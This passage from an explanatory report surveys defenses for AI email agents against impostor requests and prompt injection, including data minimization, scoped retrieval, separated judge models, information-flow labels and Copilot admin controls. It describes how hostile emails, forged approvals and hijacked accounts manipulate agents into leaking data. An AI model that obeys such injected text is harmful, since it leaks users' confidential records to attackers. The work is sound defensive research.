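*S* is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is lower for recipients the company trusts more, ranging from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1 for an outside service without a contract. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postal code score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the software changes the location to "New York, NY", the total drops to 0.

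Across 60 simulated scenarios, ToolMinimize cut the average cost from 11.68 to 0.59, and every rewritten request remained valid. A stricter filter reached 0.47 but let only 3% of the scenarios through, because it blocks any request that would send highly sensitive details to an outside service, and 97% of the scenarios had such details.

Removing data can leave a request valid but useless. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed a necessary address. The losses also reflect only the details that the software detected, and its standard version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses.

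ToolMinimize's main weakness for an email agent is how it handles the message body. The basic version treats the whole body as necessary, so it gives an email a score of zero for unnecessary disclosure and leaves any private details in place. An optional layer uses GPT-4o to judge each detail separately. In a further test, it removed the unneeded details it found from all 14 emails. ToolMinimize could therefore reduce accidental disclosures to a supplier, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads, and Li and Xu say it isn't meant to address prompt injection.

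*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter, Minim, that reduces what the agent reads. It runs on the user's device and filters the description of the screen before an agent on a remote server receives it. A small trained model scores each screen element for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the task. Minim then removes what the task doesn't need, masks what is necessary but sensitive, and keeps the rest. If a login code appears in a notification while the manager is answering an email, the agent should get the email without the code.

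In 662 test cases based on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, Minim kept about 12% of the page elements. It kept 95% of the elements that Yu and colleagues had labeled critical to the task, and 99% of the critical buttons and input fields. Exposure of sensitive but irrelevant content fell to about a tenth of its original level. Yu and colleagues did not have an agent carry out the tasks, so these figures don't show whether one would have succeeded with the remaining elements.

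All of these experiments measure whether a system can still do its task, or at least has the information it needs, but not how well an agent judges a sender's standing. That is a serious limitation here, because the details they removed were mostly incidental to the task, while the finance director's identity and his history with the manager are the evidence the agent uses to judge his request.

### Which facts help a judgment

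Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) address this question more directly in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*. They gave three models short descriptions of someone sharing information, such as an insurance agent sending a client's details to a coworker, and asked whether this was acceptable. On the larger of two sets of cases, the models were right 86% to 92% of the time when they approved, but they approved only 63% to 76% of the acceptable cases. In the insurance case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly approved because it assumed that the company had suitable security rules, which the description didn't mention.

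Yi and colleagues then added different kinds of context. Arbitrary background, such as a former student's award for environmental work, made little difference. Facts about the five parameters of contextual integrity helped more. Facts that settled what the models had been assuming helped most, such as whether the person had consented, whether the recipient was authorized, or whether the two sides had an established practice of sharing. Precision, the share of approvals that were right, rose by up to 13.3%, and the share of acceptable cases approved rose by up to 22.3%.

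This favors the reduced version of the supplier-list records. It can be short and still include the kinds of facts that helped, such as whether the finance director is authorized and whether he has received such lists before. However, Yi and colleagues had a model write the added context to fit the answer they already knew to be correct. A real company's records may be incomplete or misleading. There were also no attackers trying to make an unacceptable request look acceptable. The experiment shows that a few relevant facts can improve a judgment about sharing, but it doesn't compare them with a full archive or show how well they would expose an impostor.

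### Who decides what the agent needs

Letting the agent choose what to disclose is convenient but unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to pick the minimum without the search, the models mostly disclosed more than necessary. They tended to generalize details they could have removed, even though their instructions said that removal protected privacy better.

An attacker can also influence the choice of data if the agent has already read the hostile email. An impostor who wants the prices can claim that the finance director's request requires ten years of supplier correspondence. If the agent accepts the claim, it requests the archive, and minimization doesn't protect the prices. The same danger arises when a separate model makes the choice but reads the email first. Minim's scoring model, for instance, would process any hostile message on the screen. It only produces scores, which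 may make it harder to manipulate than a model that follows written instructions, but Yu and colleagues did not test it against prompt injection.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a solution in *AirGapAgent* that uses two models. The first reads the user's task and data, but nothing the outsider writes, and selects what the task requires. The second talks to the outsider but receives only that selection, so an attacker who deceives it can get nothing more. If the outsider legitimately needs something else, the system asks the user.

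Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the information it should have withheld when the outsider just asked for it, but only 45% when the outsider invented a reason. With the separate selection step, the agent protected 97% even when the outsider invented a reason. It was somewhat less useful, giving out 87% of the information it should have shared, compared with 98% without the selection step. The models are now old, but the protection comes mainly from keeping the data away from the second model, so it should depend less on how easily that model is fooled.

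This approach depends on a clear task. When the selecting model knew only the general area, such as health or recommendations, average protection fell from 97% to 69%, even without an attack. This is a problem for email agents. The selecting model can infer fairly well which data an agent needs to "book a table for dinner", but the purchasing manager has told her agent to handle routine requests from colleagues, which could involve almost anything. The data the agent needs depends on the request in each email, which the selecting model is not allowed to read.

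The company could avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which facts the agent receives. For every incoming message, ordinary software would look up the sender's address and give the agent the matching directory entry, the reporting line and the number of past exchanges. The attacker can still control whose facts the agent receives by choosing the address, but nothing he writes in the body of the email can make the software supply more. When those facts were not enough, as with the supplier's special price, the agent would have to ask the manager.

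## Limiting what the agent can look up and send

When a fixed set of facts isn't enough to judge a request, the purchasing manager's agent has to search for more or ask her. A company that lets the agent search can still limit the damage from a hostile email by narrowing what each search returns or by controlling what the agent does with the results.

### Three limits on a lookup

Most products, including Microsoft's Copilot, limit the agent to what the user has permission to read, so the purchasing manager's agent can still search her whole mailbox. Copilot can also read any shared mailbox the user has access to, according to *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), published by Office 365 IT Pros, a website for administrators. If the purchasing manager helps run the address where suppliers send invoices, her agent can read anything a stranger sends there.

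Scoped retrieval limits a lookup to what the task or decision requires. To judge the finance director's request for the supplier list, the agent could search only his directory entry, his place in the org chart and his correspondence with the manager. If the manager's mailbox holds 50,000 messages and 400 of them are to or from him, the search covers 0.8% of the mailbox. As with the fixed facts, software should set this scope from the sender's address so that the email's wording can't widen it.

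A company can also limit retrieval by the origin of the text, for example by keeping all outside mail out of the model's input. That would have stopped EchoLeak, which began with an outsider's email. This limit suits an assistant that summarizes internal documents, but an agent that judges senders often has to assess outside mail. If the filter removes all outside mail, the agent never receives the message from the supplier's new representative. If the filter lets only that message through, the agent can't find the email in which her predecessor announced the handover.

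The origin of an email is more useful for deciding what the agent may do next. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's email could keep reading but lose its permission to send.

### What administrators can set in Copilot

Administrators can now use Purview, Microsoft's data protection service, to stop Copilot from citing, summarizing or otherwise drawing on email from outside domains. The control is off by default. Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), a notice to administrators, dates the public preview to June 2026 and the general release to June 2027, about four months later than previously planned. According to Microsoft's roadmap, the control also covers agents that companies build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot.

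Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the preview in which turning on the rule stopped Copilot from finding a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule compares the sender's domain with the company's list of domains. It applies to old mail as well as new, so Copilot can answer the same question differently once the rule is on. Mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account also counts as external.

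The article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives, because many employees would lose useful mail from partners if it applied to everyone. This would require a grouping feature that at least an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation lists as unsupported for Copilot rules, so an administrator should test it first. The purchasing manager is a difficult case either way, because dealing with outsiders all day makes her a likely target and also means she would lose more useful mail than most employees.

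Checking the domain also leaves gaps. A hostile email from a colleague's hijacked account counts as internal, and a stranger's email that a colleague has forwarded presumably does too.

Administrators can also exclude emails and files by sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential". Copilot may still list a labeled item among its sources, but it doesn't use the content. According to Microsoft's documentation, the exclusion applies only to emails sent since the start of 2025, so most of a ten-year archive isn't covered. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* reports that Microsoft is extending the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on the user's own computer.

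Other settings apply to web searches and incoming mail. One stops Copilot from searching the web when the user's prompt contains information such as a card number, but it checks only the text the user types, not uploaded files. Another, announced in Microsoft's *MC1411435* (2026), excludes up to 1,000 web domains as sources. Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's mail security service, now quarantines messages it identifies as prompt injections. This is on by default for eligible customers, according to Microsoft's *MC1422060*. None of these settings restricts a lookup to records about one sender.

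### A gate outside the model

Fixed rules can make the access decision instead of the model. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) put a gate between the model and the document store. Before the system fetches a document, the gate checks the requester's role, the people assigned to that requester and the document's labels. It refuses anything the policy doesn't expressly permit. Persuasive wording can't change the decision because the gate never reads the wording of the request.

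Thornton and colleagues tested the gate in an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, or 2,520 combinations of person and document. The gate followed its written policy in all of them, as expected of fixed rules, so the results for the labels are more informative. When language models wrote the labels, they chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents but got the exact list of permitted roles right for only 23% to 80%, depending on the model. Each model labeled the same documents five times, and between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between rounds.

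If a company had a model label its archive, its access policy would therefore depend partly on chance. Thornton and colleagues recommend that accountable people decide who may see what, while models may help describe what a document contains. That is practical for a few hundred contracts, but not for reviewing ten years of email one message at a time.

With an email agent, the gate could treat either the purchasing manager or the sender as the requester. If it is the manager, the gate permits everything she may see, which a hostile email can exploit. If it is the sender, the gate enforces the strict rule that David C passes on, and the agent can't check who the supplier's new representative is. Scoped retrieval needs a rule in between that specifies what the agent may look up about this sender for this kind of request. The gate could enforce such a rule, but Thornton and colleagues assume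 that everyone acts in good faith and that a login has already confirmed who is asking, and neither assumption holds for incoming email.

### Separating the judge from the email handler

A company can also let a model read all the records but give it no way to send anything. A second model handles the email and can reply, but it never sees the records.

For the supplier list, the email handler could read the finance director's message and fill in a short form stating what he wants. Ordinary software would add the address the message came from. The judge would read the form, search the directory, the org chart and the archive, and return one of three verdicts: send, refuse or ask the manager. If the verdict is "send", software would attach the list and mail it to the finance director's address in the directory, even if the email gave a different reply address.

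The short list of verdicts limits how much the judge can reveal. A choice from *k* options carries at most

log₂ *k* bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three options carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the judge could explain itself in free text, the explanation could contain whole messages from the archive. Repeated queries add up, but even ten verdicts carry no more than 16 bits, about as much as two characters of ordinary text.

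The verdict can still be wrong, because the form contains whatever the handler took from the email, and a false claim can reach the judge that way. A mistaken "send" releases the supplier list, which may be all the attacker wanted. The limit of 1.6 bits applies only to what leaks from the records the judge consulted, not to what the sender asked for.

In 2023, Willison proposed a related split called the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a second model plans and acts without seeing it. A company could combine the two splits so that no single model reads a stranger's email, searches the archive and sends mail.

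### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control is a more general way to enforce such separations. Every piece of data carries labels. Before each action, software outside the model checks these labels against fixed rules and blocks the action if it would break one, regardless of the model's output.

The labels usually cover confidentiality (who may receive the data) and integrity (whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence an action). *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, traces them to two much older computer security models, Bell–LaPadula and Biba.

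Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES. In its richer form, the confidentiality label lists the people who may read something, and data made from two sources may go only to people on both lists. Suppose the manager, her deputy and the finance director may read an internal cost analysis, while the manager, her deputy and a supplier may read a price agreement. Then

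{manager, deputy, finance director} ∩ {manager, deputy, supplier} = {manager, deputy}

and a summary of both documents may go only to the manager and her deputy. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted.

Two rules use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. If an impostor asks for the supplier list from an outside address, the first rule stops the agent from sending anything in response, even if the model is completely fooled, because his email is untrusted. The second rule alone would also stop the list from going to his address.

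Someone still has to supply the labels. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, which software can do for a whole archive without using a model. The result is only approximate, because a colleague may have a good reason to see an email she wasn't sent.

Under these rules, an agent loses most of its abilities as soon as it reads anything untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward the manager's three latest emails to a colleague, the model can pass the variable to the sending tool without reading the emails. If a task requires information from the text, the model can query a quarantined model whose output must follow a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the format to the label, so a rule can allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text but block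 a paragraph.

### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced the number to 21, and enforcing the rules reduced it to zero. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues decided AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

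The rules also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three settings and did worse in travel, where the model often mishandled the variables. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less.

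The security result also needs updating. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because leading models now resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defense. But FIDES's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, as long as the labels and rules are right. It covers only data the agent sends directly, so someone who can watch which actions the agent takes may still infer a little from them.

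CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter than FIDES. It derives a plan from the user's request, and nothing the agent reads later can change that plan. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider its guarantees comparable to those of FIDES and say such defenses reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But in *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and colleagues (2026) cite a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL completed none. The purchasing manager's instruction to handle routine requests from colleagues is also open-ended, because the right plan depends on what each email asks for.

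### When the approval arrives by email

Strict isolation also blocks genuine approvals. Suppose the manager has told her agent that a supplier list may go out once the finance director agrees, and he replies "Fine, send it." If the system treats all email as untrusted to stop forged approvals from triggering actions, his reply can't trigger one either. FIDES had the same problem in banking, where many tasks required it to follow instructions in a file, which its rules forbade.

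One defense is to have a quarantined model read the email and report only whether it contains an approval, so hostile text can't make the agent do something unrelated, such as forwarding the mailbox. This helps much less when the approval itself is forged, because the attacker then needs only a "yes". Kravchenko and colleagues concede that a manipulated model can return a false answer from the permitted list.

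Software could also trust some senders more than others. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a company could accept approvals only from the finance director's verified work account. This restores ordinary business practice and stops an impostor who writes from another address, but an attacker who has taken over the director's account gains the same trust.

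Kolluri and colleagues involve the user instead. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and can ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which the system then treats as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The experiment assumed that people make these decisions correctly, but a manager who skims a long email before endorsing it also endorses any hostile sentence she missed.

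In APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, each approval covers one recipient and one set of contents, so a hijacked agent can't reuse it for another message. When APPA blocks an action, it gives the agent ways to proceed. The agent may have to complete an earlier step, get approval from an authorized person or program, or pass the data through approved software that removes sensitive content. It can also read untrusted text in a separate branch that returns only a fixed-format answer. With APPA, the finance director could approve the supplier list by logging in to a purchasing system, and his email would only prompt the agent to check there.

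Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 20 simulated office workflows. APPA completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. This comparison favors APPA because the FIDES versions tested had no rules for several things the workflows required, such as sending only to an exact recipient.

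Kravchenko and colleagues also removed parts of APPA, which is a better test of the reply to the objection. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full version completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without the separate branches and 35.0% without the instructions on how to proceed. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Blocking alone was therefore enough to stop the attacks, but most of the useful work depended on giving the agent a permitted way to continue. The workflows had clear rules written in advance, which a purchasing manager's inbox mostly lacks.

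### Checking what goes out

A company can also inspect each message just before sending it. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes software that intercepts the agent's draft and lists what the email must keep, what it should express more vaguely and what it must not add. A small model on the company's own computers rewrites the draft to match, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the result. Only the exact text that passed can go out. If three rewrites fail, the software blocks the email.

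Cai and colleagues compared this with a checker that returns rejected drafts to the original agent. Across 149 email tasks, the number with sensitive leaks fell from 17 to 6, and the share of usable emails rose from 85.2% to 92.6%. When the requests pressed for exact figures or raw records, the number with leaks fell only from 42 to 28, nearly one task in five. The model that counted the leaks came from the same family as the checker and may have missed some of the same leaks.

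Outgoing checks are best at catching details that don't belong in the message, such as a colleague's diagnosis in a delivery update. The supplier list is harder to check, because the finance director may properly receive the same attachment that would be a leak if sent to an impostor. A check on email also misses data that leaves by other routes, such as the image used in EchoLeak.

Agent-Sentry, from Sequeira and colleagues, instead checks where the details of an action came from. From records of past runs, it learns which sequences of actions are normal and whether details such as recipients usually come from the user or from outside text. If the pattern is ambiguous, it compares sensitive values with a list from earlier legitimate runs. A language model decides the remaining cases. In the supplier-list example, a reply address that appears only in the suspicious email would count against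 sending, and the address the manager has used for years would count in favor.

On two public benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. At that rate, it would still interrupt about ten tasks a week for an agent that handles 200 legitimate ones. On a larger test set that Sequeira and colleagues built, it did worse with the shopping and software development agents, whose legitimate actions often use values from untrusted text. An email agent has the same problem whenever it replies to an outsider for the first time.

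The tests of Agent-Sentry replayed recorded runs, so no attacker could adapt to the defense. Agent-Sentry also can't reliably catch a false value in otherwise ordinary content, such as a realistic invoice with the attacker's account number. A request that looks just like the finance director's would be similarly hard to catch.

The last check is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. They also note that an attacker may try to manipulate what the prompt displays, and suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which the attacker can't change. The purchasing manager could decide much better if the prompt showed that the request came from outside the company and that the reply address isn't in the directory than if it showed only "Send supplier list?"

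### One request through four designs

The table below shows how four designs handle the supplier-list request. In the genuine case, the finance director writes from his work account and mentions last week's supplier review. In the hostile case, an outsider writes under the director's name from a different address, mentions the same review and includes a forged approval from the manager.

"M" marks entries measured in a related experiment, and "R" marks entries that follow from reasoning. The measurements come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

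| Design | Judging the genuine request | Judging the hostile request | Data exposed if the email hijacks the agent | Manager's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | Can't confirm the address or the review, so it guesses or asks (R) | Forged emails refined against an agent without an archive succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios (M) | The email itself, and the supplier list if the agent can open it (R) | High if the agent asks each time (R) |
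| Full archive | Finds the review and sends the list (R). With past exchanges in view, models carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests (M) | Can find the wrong address and the missing approval if it searches well (R) | Up to everything the manager can open, if the agent can keep searching (R) | Low (R) |
| Scoped lookup | Finds the review, but may miss a promise of confidentiality to a supplier (R) | Finds no records for the address, so it refuses or asks (R) | Very little from the records, because the address matches nothing (R) | Moderate, since the agent asks when the scope is too narrow (R) |
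| Separate judge | Can find both the review and the promise, and returns a verdict (R) | Can find the wrong address and the missing approval, and returns "refuse" or "ask" (R) | At most 1.6 bits from the records per verdict, plus the list if the verdict is wrong (R) | Depends on how often the verdict is "ask" (R). Two label-based agents needed 19.2 and 36.8 human decisions across AgentDojo (M) |

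If the attacker has taken over the finance director's real account, no design is likely to detect the attack without a check outside email, such as a phone call.

The designs still differ in what else the attacker can take. If the agent can search the full archive, he may obtain the manager's correspondence with everyone else. Scoped lookup mostly gives him messages between the manager and the director, which he can already read in the director's mailbox. With the separate judge, he gets a verdict and, if it is "send", the supplier list, which the software mails to the account he controls.
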